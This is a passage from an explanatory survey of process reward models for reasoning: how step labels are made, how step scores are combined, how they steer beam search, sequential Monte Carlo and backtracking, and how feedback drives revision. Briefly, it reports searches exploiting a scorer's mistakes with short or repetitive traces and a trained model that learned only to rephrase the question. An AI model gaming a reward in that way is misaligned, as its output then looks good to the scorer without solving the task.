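| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels had the best average for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The scorer trained on sampled labels did best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad-level ones. On the hardest set, it recognised only 54% of the flawless traces as flawless, compared with 86% for the scorer trained on human labels. One would expect this if many valid steps on hard problems were labelled 0 because no continuation succeeded.

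The order reverses in the last column, though the differences are small. Best-of-N counts only the final answer, and when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues checked solutions by hand, they found that their model often reached correct answers through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. A scorer that detects those flaws may pass over a solution whose answer is right. Finding errors and picking answers are therefore separate abilities, and testing one is a poor way to measure the other.

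To reduce the noise, the team kept only solutions for which the judge model and the sampled continuations agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this subset found errors far better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Hard labels also worked better than soft ones, but only after the filtering. A soft label of 0.4 on a valid step trains the network to give valid steps middling scores. The best rule for hard labels was the lenient one from *Math-Shepherd*, which marks a step as valid after a single success. Requiring two or more successes made the scorer worse at both finding errors and choosing answers. These results favour hard labels for a scorer that judges validity, but the fraction of successes is the natural label for one that estimates value.

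The finished 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, and its choices among eight solutions beat majority voting by 1.4 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 prompted to act as a judge, reached 87.9. A specialised process model thus takes little compute to run but is not necessarily the most accurate judge of steps.

### Final answers as the only labels

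Labelling each prefix with the result of the one trace it came from avoids sampling continuations. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model this way. It predicted after every token whether the whole solution would be correct, although they used only the last prediction. In principle, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the continuation value. But each prefix gets one continuation instead of eight, so the labels are very noisy, and they don't show which step caused a failure.

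Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use the same labels to look for the faulty step. They assume a trace is correct exactly when all its steps are correct. For each prefix, the network estimates the probability p that the prefix already contains an error, and training compares a combination of these estimates with the outcome of the trace.

The obvious combination is the maximum, since one error makes a trace wrong. It failed in their preliminary experiments. The last prefix contains the whole trace, so the network could fit every label with its final estimate alone. It gave meaningless values to all the earlier prefixes and became an outcome model. The researchers therefore use a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

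combined estimate = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α)

With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weights are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The weighted average is 0.67, compared with a maximum of 0.90 and a plain average of 0.37. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the network has to produce sensible estimates for all of them.

Jia and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions with the step labels removed. They report locating errors and choosing among best-of-N solutions better than earlier methods that learn from outcomes alone. The weak point is the assumption that a correct final answer implies correct steps. The Qwen team checked solutions by hand and found that this assumption fails most often on hard problems.

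In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also train without answer keys. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability an ordinary language model gives that sign. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The score for a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50, where 0.7 is the probability of a minus after step 3. A first error at step 2 scores 0.18, one at step 1 scores 0.10, and no error scores 0.22, so step 3 is the best guess.

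The method computes such scores for several traces together, because language models often judge better when they can compare cases. It trains a process model to find the error positions that score highest. The trained model was up to 15 points more accurate at locating first errors than the same language model judging each trace alone. The trained model can't easily learn to spot mistakes that the language model takes for correct reasoning, since no outside label corrects that judgment.

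### Rewarding progress

A prefix can have a high value because its earlier steps were good, even if its latest step was harmful. Suppose the latest step lowers one prefix's value from 0.60 to 0.55 and raises another's from 0.30 to 0.50. A system that keeps the prefix with the higher value will keep the first.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score the change:

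progress = V(prefix with the new step) − V(prefix without it)

The two steps then get progress scores of −0.05 and +0.20. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the progress to the value, so the total reflects both how promising the prefix is and how much the latest step helped. With a multiple of 0.5, the totals are 0.525 and 0.60, and the second prefix ranks higher.

"Rewarding Progress" measures a step's progress by how much it changes a prover's success rate at finishing the solution. The prover is a different model from the one that writes the solution. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, so steps barely change the success rate of either. The paper demonstrated the problem with strong provers in training. When the reward was a strong prover's chance of success, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question.

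A convenient prover is the original model with K attempts and a perfect selector. Its success rate from a prefix is the model's coverage at K attempts. If a step raises the model's chance of success in one attempt from 0.1 to 0.3, its progress measured with one attempt is 0.20. With four attempts, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.76, a gain of 0.42. With 32, it rises from 0.97 to almost 1, a gain of 0.03. In the experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32. A weaker model can also be the better prover. For solutions from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion version gave more useful scores than the 27-billion version.

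Using the combined score to choose among 128 finished solutions gained about 4% over an outcome model. The gain exceeded 8% when the score also guided beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions and drops the rest. Measuring progress is thus most useful while a system is still choosing which partial solutions to continue.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may have to write trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. A reward function that scores progress rewards those steps if they help the model reach the answer, whereas one that scores validity would penalise them.

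### How much a single score can be trusted

A value of 0.5 for a prefix may mean that half of its continuations succeed, or only that the network has no basis for an estimate. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trains a process model on soft labels, describes estimates near 0.5 as uncertain and as having a weaker effect on training. But a value known to be exactly 0.5 isn't uncertain in this sense, and the number alone doesn't show which case applies.

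Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, have the network output two numbers. The mean μ is the estimated value. The concentration κ expresses how firmly the network holds that estimate. Together they define a beta distribution, a bell-like or flatter curve over the possible values between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

If μ is 0.75, a κ of 3 gives a σ of 0.22, and a κ of 47 gives 0.06.

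Ordinary training turns 12 successes in 16 continuations into a target of exactly 0.75. Li and colleagues instead train the network to output a curve that makes the observed count likely. A narrow curve in the wrong place produces a large loss, so the network learns to be confident only where its estimates tend to be right.

The test used mathematical problems with images and 16 candidate solutions to each. The standard process model selected the solution with the highest average score. The new one also subtracted a penalty for steps with a large σ, and it was 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on average, depending on the network. The two models differed in both training and selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

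The reliability estimate can also reduce the number of attempts. The system writes a few solutions and stops if the low end of the best one's score range is above the high end of every other solution's. Otherwise it returns to a doubtful step in a promising solution and continues from there. Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this used up to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy.

### From step scores to a score for the trace

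To choose between complete traces, a system has to reduce each trace's step scores to a single number. Three common rules take the lowest score, the product of all scores or the last step's score. These rules can rank traces differently. For example, suppose trace A has six steps, each scored 0.90, and trace B has three steps scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.88. Trace B has the higher product, but trace A has the higher lowest score and the higher last score.

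| Rule | Trace A | Trace B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.67 | B |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.88 | A |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all earlier steps are valid, then by the chain rule of probability, their product is the probability that the whole trace is valid. B is then the better choice because it has fewer steps that could be invalid.

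If the scores are continuation values, the last one already accounts for the whole trace, and A is the better choice. Multiplying the values counts the same risk repeatedly. Trace A's chance of success stayed at 90% from the first step to the last, but the product is 53%.

The Qwen team's experiments support this reasoning. With process models trained on sampled continuations, selecting answers by the last score worked clearly better than selecting by the minimum or the product. It worked worse when the training labels came from people or a judge model. *Math-Shepherd* used the minimum, although its labels come from continuations. The choice matters less with a model that scores validity well. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

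The product of the step scores penalises long traces. If every step scores 0.98, ten steps give 0.82 and fifty give 0.36. This is correct if the scores are true probabilities of validity. But if the network never scores a step above 0.98, even an obvious one, the product lowers the score of long traces even when they contain no errors.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate h, the probability that a step makes the correct answer unreachable, given that it was still reachable before. The product of the factors 1 − h is then the probability that the trace ends correctly. For trace B, h values of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.12 give the 0.67 in the table. Training requires labels for both the outcome and the first fatal step. These came from the *Math-Shepherd* data, where "fatal" means only that no sampled continuation from that step succeeded.

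Taking the minimum step score can also hide that a process model has become an outcome model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four publicly available process models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of traces. That step usually contains the answer, so the minimum in those traces was the answer's score and did not reflect the reasoning before it.

### Traces in which the model changes its mind

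Reasoning models often make an error, detect it and restart from an earlier point. Much of the work on step labels assumes this doesn't happen. Jia and colleagues define a prefix as wrong if it contains any error, so every extension of it is also wrong, and they handle self-correction with a separate adjustment. Gadetsky and colleagues label only the first error because they consider the correctness of later steps ambiguous.

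Continuation value needs no special rule for these traces. For example, a trace might have values of 0.75, 0.375, 0.85 and 0.95 after its four steps, because the second step contains a sign error and the third corrects it. A competing trace has a value of 0.70 after every step. Ranking by the last score puts the corrected trace first, 0.95 to 0.70. Ranking by the minimum (0.70 to 0.375) or the product (0.24 to 0.23) puts the steady trace first, because both penalise a mistake that no longer affects the answer.

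A rule for labelling steps by validity must specify how to treat corrections. *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a step as good if it is correct, easy to verify and sensible in context, and states that a good step can correct an earlier mistake. It also accepts logical attempts that later prove to be dead ends, which are a common part of searching for a solution.

The training data can be a problem even when the rule allows for corrections. The labels in PRM800K mostly stop at the first error, and the Qwen team deleted all steps after the first error from its data. A process model trained on such data has seen few or no examples of a model recovering from a mistake, so its scores after "wait, that's wrong" are extrapolations. Before using it on long traces from a reasoning model, a developer should check its scores on traces that go wrong and then recover.

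## Steering a search with partial scores

A system that scores prefixes can decide where to use its next tokens while the model is still writing. Search procedures differ in which properties of the score matter, so a scorer that works well in one can work badly in another.

### Four search procedures

Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes and extends only those. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used a version with two settings, N and M. With N = 16 and M = 4, it runs as follows:

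1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. A process reward model scores the 16 prefixes.
3. The system keeps the four with the highest scores (16 divided by 4) and deletes the rest.
4. The model writes four different next steps for each remaining prefix, which makes 16 again.

The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the traces are complete, for at most 40 rounds, and then chooses an answer by weighted vote. In a variant called lookahead search, the model first continues each prefix for k more steps, and the system uses the score at the end of that continuation to decide whether to keep the prefix. This takes k + 1 times as much compute.

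Monte Carlo tree search stores the whole tree and revisits it over repeated rounds. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes one round in four phases. The system first walks down from the question, choosing branches that have scored well but also trying some it has rarely visited. At the end of the stored tree, it adds possible next steps. The model then completes the trace from there (a rollout). Finally, the system scores the complete trace and updates the average score of every prefix on the path. A branch that scores poorly at first can recover, because the system may visit it again.

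Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps N prefixes, but it picks them at random. After each step, every prefix gets a weight equal to its new score divided by its score one step earlier. The system draws N prefixes with probability proportional to these weights, possibly drawing the same one several times, and the model extends each copy separately. The weight is a ratio because earlier draws have already favoured prefixes with high earlier scores. Suppose four prefixes have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Four draws produce an average of 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4 copies of them, respectively. The last prefix survives with probability 0.34, while a beam search that keeps the top two would always delete it.

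Reweighting works on a single trace. At each point, the system multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by the score of the prefix with that token added, then samples in proportion to these products. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the extended prefixes score 0.1 and 0.6, the products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the new probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The same method works for whole steps.

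| Procedure | What the score has to get right | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | A promising prefix ranks near the top at every step | Deletes the prefix for good |
| Tree search with rollouts | Complete traces rank in the right order | Wastes rollouts on poor branches |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | How much each step changes a prefix's value | Leaves good prefixes with fewer copies, or none |
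| Reweighting | How the values of possible next tokens compare | Makes a wrong turn more likely, with no way back |

### What exact values would save

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy problem in which the possible gain from partial scores is easy to calculate. A model writes the letters a, b and c at random, each with probability 1/3, and a text is correct if it contains no c. With 20 letters, a text is correct with probability (2/3)^20, so a system that checks only complete texts needs about 3,300 attempts to find a correct one. With 400 letters, it needs about 10^70.

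The continuation value of a prefix is (2/3)^m if it contains no c, where m is the number of letters still to come, and zero if it does. Reweighting with these values rules out the letter c at every step, so it produces a correct text of 400 letters in 400 steps. Every correct text is equally likely, just as it would be if the system sampled complete texts and discarded the wrong ones.

Settling the 400 letters one at a time takes exponentially fewer attempts than generating complete texts until one has every letter right, because the attempts needed for each letter add up instead of multiplying.

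Anyone can work out the exact values in this problem, but calculating them for a mathematics or programming problem is usually intractable, so the system has to use a learned estimate.

### How a search loses the right answer

Once beam search has deleted every prefix that leads to a correct answer, continuing the search cannot recover one. Suppose a search takes 100 steps and has a 99% chance at each step of keeping at least one prefix that can still succeed. The chance that one is left at the end is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The risk of losing them all is smaller for a model that often corrects its own mistakes.

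*Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K. Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes, 10 minutes faster than James, so James takes 180. A process reward model assigned scores of 0.657 and 0.648 to two partial solutions that correctly added the 10 minutes, and 0.710 and 0.661 to two that subtracted them and got 160. A beam search that keeps the two highest-scoring of these four would discard both correct ones.

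Lee, Yang and colleagues blame the training labels, which mark a whole step as wrong even if only its last few tokens are. The network therefore learns to give low scores to text that also occurs in good steps. They trained a scorer on separate labels for each token. In this example, it gave the correct step 0.777 and the wrong ones at most 0.448.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fail even with exact values. For example, suppose rewards are continuous and a model is equally likely to start with opening A, which always leads to a reward of 0.6, or opening B, which leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A has a value of 0.6 and B has a value of 0.5, so a beam of width one keeps A and gets 0.6 every time. Reweighting chooses A with probability 0.6/1.1 and B with probability 0.5/1.1, and after B it always takes the path to a reward of 1, so its average reward is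 0.78.

### Small errors in long texts

Rohatgi and colleagues use the three letters again to show how errors grow. Suppose the score is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. Any prefix containing a c still scores zero.

Reweighting should now write a and b equally often. Instead, it writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, so 400 letters contain about 210 a's on average instead of 200. Under correct sampling, the number of a's has a standard deviation of 10, so this average is about one standard deviation too high. Every text is still valid, so checking the outputs one by one doesn't reveal the error. But a particular text with 210 a's is now 1.1^20, or 6.7, times as likely as one with 190, when both should be equally likely.

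The error, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length. At 40,000 letters, the average is off by 9.5 standard deviations, and almost none of the system's texts resemble a correct sample.

The system loses only variety in this example, but in another of their examples it loses reward because the score arrives one step late. A model writes zeros and ones at random, while the target distribution requires 73% of the digits to be ones. Each prefix gets the value of the prefix one digit shorter, which is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But both possible next digits then have the same score, so reweighting changes nothing and only half the digits are ones.

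### Going back at random

A late score is still useful to a system that can go back, because it shows whether the previous digit was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, extends reweighting by letting the system either add a step to the current prefix or delete the last one. The weight of each new step is still the model's probability for it times the score of the extended prefix. The weight of going back is the score of the current prefix.

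Suppose the current prefix scores 0.4 and has two possible next steps, one with probability 0.7 and score 0.1, the other with probability 0.3 and score 0.6. The weights for going forward are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the weight for going back is 0.40, so the system goes back with probability 0.62. If the scores were exact, the forward weights would add up to the current prefix's score, and the system would go forward and back equally often. Here they add up to only 0.25, so the score of 0.4 was too high given the next steps, which makes the system more likely to go back.

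A prefix's score determines both how readily the system enters it and how readily it leaves. An error in that score changes how much the system moves through that part of the tree, but the effects on entering and leaving cancel. In the long run, the system reaches each complete trace with the right relative frequency, provided complete traces get their true reward. A checker that works only on complete traces can supply that reward, while a learned scorer guides the search through partial ones.

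Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works efficiently if every prefix score is within a fixed factor of the true value. For a text of H steps, the number of moves needed to get close to the target distribution grows roughly as H². A run may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating it until it stops at a complete one raises the growth to H³, but a small change to the algorithm brings it back to H². For 400 letters, H² is 160,000, which is far more than the 400 steps of plain reweighting but far less than 10^70 attempts.

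They also prove a weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average and for systems without a true final reward. In these cases, most traces that should be likely keep a reasonable share of their probability, so running the algorithm several times and choosing the best result can find a good one. The bound on the number of moves grows as H^5, too fast to be useful for long texts.

The experiments used small tasks. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, and the researchers compared 1,000 valid outputs from each method with the target distribution. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 with plain reweighting. The variety of data types and the share of distinct test cases were about the same. In another task, a model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter e. Backtracking produced more coherent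 sentences than the usual method, which only blocks forbidden tokens as they come up. None of the tasks required long reasoning, and the improvements usually took extra computation. The implementation also stopped at the first complete text, which can bias the results.

### How accurate the scores have to be

The Bellman error measures how far a score departs from the rule that a prefix's value equals the average value one step later. If the error is ε, a prefix's score and the average score one step later differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε. In the three-letter example, the error is 5%.

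Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that sequential Monte Carlo is efficient if the Bellman error is no more than about 1/T, where T is the number of steps. The computation required then grows as T² instead of exponentially. The error could therefore be up to about 5% per step for a trace of 20 reasoning steps, but only about 0.25% for one of 400. This favours scoring long steps over scoring every token, as long as the scorer is equally accurate on both.

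They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case if it can only sample from the model and look up scores. The time such an algorithm needs grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With an error of 5%, this factor is about 1.9 for 20 steps and about 450,000 for 400 steps.

This is consistent with the result on backtracking, which allows a fixed error at any length, because the two papers limit different kinds of error. Rohatgi and colleagues limit how far each score is from its true value, while Zhu and Lu limit how much scores disagree from one step to the next. In the three-letter example, disagreements of 5% never add up to more than a 10% error, and backtracking works well. If 400 disagreements of 5% were all in the same direction, the score would be wrong by a factor of 300 million.

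The theorem on sequential Monte Carlo describes how the cost grows, and it is of little use for choosing a number of prefixes. A sufficient number, according to Zhu and Lu, is

N = L^6 × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

Here L is the largest factor by which one step can change the score, and δ is the acceptable error in the output distribution. With 20 steps, a Bellman error of 5%, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 1.7 million prefixes. Real systems may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

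The proofs for beam search cover a version without partial rewards. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the search ranks prefixes by the probability the model assigns them and uses a reward model only on complete traces. It estimates each token's probability by sampling, so in a large vocabulary, some of the thousands of rare tokens will come up by chance and look more likely than they are. These can push the right prefix out of the beam.

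He et al. show that this can take many samples. If the right token has probability 1/C at each step, in some cases the search loses the correct answer at least half the time even with C²/16 samples per prefix, which is 156 samples for a token with a probability of 2%. Discarding tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold reduces the number of samples needed to roughly C instead of C².

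The guarantee holds only if the correct prefix is more probable than every other prefix of the same length, by a sufficient margin. On hard problems, a model may well assign a higher probability to a wrong prefix. When the condition fails, a beam of width one in some cases loses the correct answer at least three times in four, however many samples it takes. A reward that can score prefixes is useful in these cases because it can favour a correct prefix to which the model assigns a low probability.

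### Why wider beams can do worse

A noisy score limits how many candidates a search can usefully compare. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, treat each score as the candidate's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One of n candidates is right, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. Among many wrong candidates, some will have lucky scores, and the luckiest gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Search is likely to help as long as this gain is smaller than Δ, which means that n can be at most

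1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

The limit is 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8.4 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. In their setup, a beam of width k extends each of its k prefixes in k ways and compares the k² results, so the largest useful widths are 1, 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the score therefore allows a much wider search. The limit is conservative, because a beam keeps several prefixes and more than one candidate may be right.

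They tested this on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One score was the model's own confidence in the text, and the other came from the *Math-Shepherd* process model. The table compares a single attempt with a beam of width four.

| Model | Single attempt | Width 4, process model | Change with width 4, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |
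| Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% | about 0 |

The search algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the scores. But a beam search of width four generates 16 continuations at every step, and it was compared with a single attempt. Best-of-16 sampling with the same process model might have improved the results as much.

### Search against best-of-N

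Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search at equal budgets in 2024, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH. A budget of 64 meant 64 complete attempts for best-of-N, or 64 candidates at every step for beam search. The budget didn't include the compute used for scoring.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than both at the same budget, because its more accurate scores didn't make up for the extra text it generated.

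The results also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five levels by the model's solve rate over 2,048 attempts. At the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. It did consistently better than best-of-N at the third and fourth levels, and no method made much progress at the hardest level. They attribute the decline on easy problems to the model already finding right answers, so that a stronger search mostly exploits the scorer's mistakes. Some of the traces it found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Beam search is more exposed to this over-optimisation than best-of-N because it selects at every step.

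Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the attempts, for example 16 instead of 64. The researchers didn't count the 2,048 attempts per problem they used to estimate difficulty, so a real system would save less.

The advantage of search is harder to find with newer models and scorers. Cinquin and colleagues used 23 sets of problems to test a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the process model the Qwen team trained for it.

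| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coverage at eight attempts | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 71.9% |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring prefix | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. Both kinds of search also generated considerably more text than best-of-8, so they would be unlikely to outperform it at equal compute.

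The scores were less reliable earlier in a trace. Near the end, their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5, but ten steps earlier it was only 0.37. Some decline is unavoidable, because a prefix can still lead to a right or wrong answer. Early decisions in a search, which affect the most possible traces, are therefore based on the least reliable scores. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of complete traces, which may be why it ranked best among the search methods on average.

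Better scorers can change this, and the choice of scorer matters more in search than in best-of-N. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RSP, a process model that tracks whether a trace contains an unresolved error. For each step, RSP estimates the probability that the step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier mistake. If a prefix is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.3, the new score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

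They tested it in beam search with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The search kept four prefixes and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The problems came from MATH500 and Gaokao, a set based on China's university entrance exam.

| Scorer | MATH500: 4 | 8 | 12 | Gaokao: 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 67.9% |
| The Qwen team's process model | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
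| Trained on final answers only | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 61.7% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Trained on human step labels only | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 52.7% |

With RSP, writing more continuations helped on both sets. With the other scorers it made little consistent difference.

The same model solved 65.8% of MATH500 problems in a single attempt, so beam search with the last scorer was worse than no search. But that scorer raised accuracy to 76.0% in best-of-N, averaged over N from 8 to 128. The Qwen team's process model beat RSP in best-of-N, 79.9% to 78.3%, but did worse in beam search. Gan and colleagues also tested six versions of RSP with parts removed or simplified, and each lost more accuracy in beam search than in best-of-N. Removing the repair probability, for example, lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in beam search and 0.8 in best-of-N. A good result in best-of-N is therefore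 weak evidence that a scorer can guide a search.

These figures don't show whether RSP makes search better than best-of-N at equal compute. Its best beam search result is 1.5 points above its best-of-N average, but that average mixes budgets from 8 to 128 attempts.

For models trained to reason at length, the evidence about wide beams is clearer than the evidence about process rewards. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA. When the beam held more than two prefixes, accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. But their beam search ranked prefixes by the model's own probabilities, the kind of score that also failed in Dalal and colleagues' experiment. The results are a reason not to steer a search with those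 probabilities, but they don't show how well a learned process reward would work with the same models.

Beam search can also work on open-ended questions if a judge model scores the prefixes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a 2026 study of such judges, a judge given grading criteria rated the potential of each unfinished response from 0 to 100. Expanding the search from 4 continuations and one retained prefix to 20 continuations and five retained prefixes improved results in every setting. Most searches beat a single direct answer, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with search on a set of science questions, particularly when the searches were small.

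### The cost of scoring every step

Counting only generated tokens understates the computation that search requires. In best-of-N, a process model reads each complete trace once, but in beam search it must score each step before the generating model can continue. If the scorer starts from the beginning each time, it reads 21,000 tokens instead of 2,000 for a trace of 20 steps with 100 tokens each. Storing the scorer's earlier computations avoids this repetition but takes up memory.

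Prefixes with short steps also have to wait, because the system can't choose which prefixes to keep until the longest step is finished and scored. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, measured this delay with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter scorer. The median share of running time spent waiting was between 20% and 55%, and was higher on harder problems.

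A system can use this time to extend a finished prefix before knowing whether it will be kept. With a beam of four, this raised the average number of active prefixes per question from about three to six and the number of scoring calls to between two and three times the original. Answers came faster when few people were using the system, but with more than eight questions at once, this method was slower than waiting because the extra prefixes competed for the same chip.

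Jeong and colleagues' own system, SpecScale, limits the extra work by dropping a prefix as soon as enough others have higher scores, sharing computation between identical prefixes, and collecting scoring requests into larger batches. On MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, it handled 2.18 times as much work per second as the simple version of this approach, with similar accuracy.

Branching also disrupts the batching of requests and the sharing of stored computations, which fast serving software uses to make ordinary sampling efficient (*Beyond Repeated Sampling*, 2026). Independent attempts avoid most of these problems because they don't have to wait for one another. In Dalal and colleagues' experiment, one run of the width-four search on a single subject took about a week on an A100, a data-centre chip, and they tested no wider beams. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey,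 lists the amount of computing required and the quality of the reward as the two main obstacles to tree search. The two are connected because a more accurate score lets a search keep fewer prefixes, and so use less computing, without losing the right one.

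## Returning the reward to the model so that it can revise

In the searches above, a program uses the scores to keep or delete prefixes, and the model never sees them. A revision loop shows the model the result of each attempt:

1. The model writes a complete attempt.
2. A reward function scores it.
3. The system adds the attempt and the result to the prompt.
4. The model writes a revised attempt.

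Steps 2 to 4 repeat until an attempt passes or the budget runs out. The weights stay fixed, so the feedback affects the model only through the text in its prompt.

### What each kind of feedback contains

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The first attempt sorts the list and returns the number in the middle position. This works for lists of odd length, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers. The test suite has six lists of odd length and four of even length, so the program passes six of the ten tests.

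| Feedback | What the model receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The code is wrong | What is wrong, where, and how to fix it |
| A number | 6 of 10 tests passed | Which lists fail, and why |
| Location | The first error is in the last line | What is wrong with that line |
| Test output | For 1, 2, 3, 4 the result was 3, not 2.5 | Which line causes this, and which other lists fail |
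| Critique | Average the two middle numbers if the length is even | How to write it, if the critique is right |

A numeric score becomes more useful over several attempts. Suppose the second program averages two neighbouring numbers for every list. It handles even-length lists correctly but gets the six odd-length ones wrong, so the score drops from six to four, which shows that the change made the program worse. A pass-or-fail reward would not show this, because both programs fail.

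The count still doesn't show what to change next. *Feedback Descent* (2025) argues that written feedback can show this. Under certain assumptions about feedback quality, the number of revisions needn't grow with the number of things the model could change, whereas methods that use only a score slow down exponentially as that number grows. The assumptions matter because a critique can describe an error that isn't there.

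### Revision without outside feedback

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a loop in which one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, using three prompts and no extra training. The results, which *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints, depended heavily on the task. GPT-4's score for rewriting a text to have the opposite sentiment rose from 3.8 to 36.2, but its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1.

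In *Reflexion* (2023), the model turns an outside result, such as a failed test, into a written note, which the system adds to the next prompt. For the median function, the note might be "treat lists of even length separately". The method raised success by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by as much as 11% on the Python tasks in HumanEval.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models without outside feedback struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly concluded that self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for it, or on a few unusually suitable tasks.

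Reasoning models often check their work as they write, but in late 2025, asking them to revise a finished answer still helped little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and judged each answer against a checklist of about ten criteria. Over five turns without feedback, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points. When the prompt listed the criteria an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Most of the checklists come from reference answers, so this feedback gives away much of what a good answer contains. Even so, the result suggests that the models had more trouble finding what was missing than writing it.

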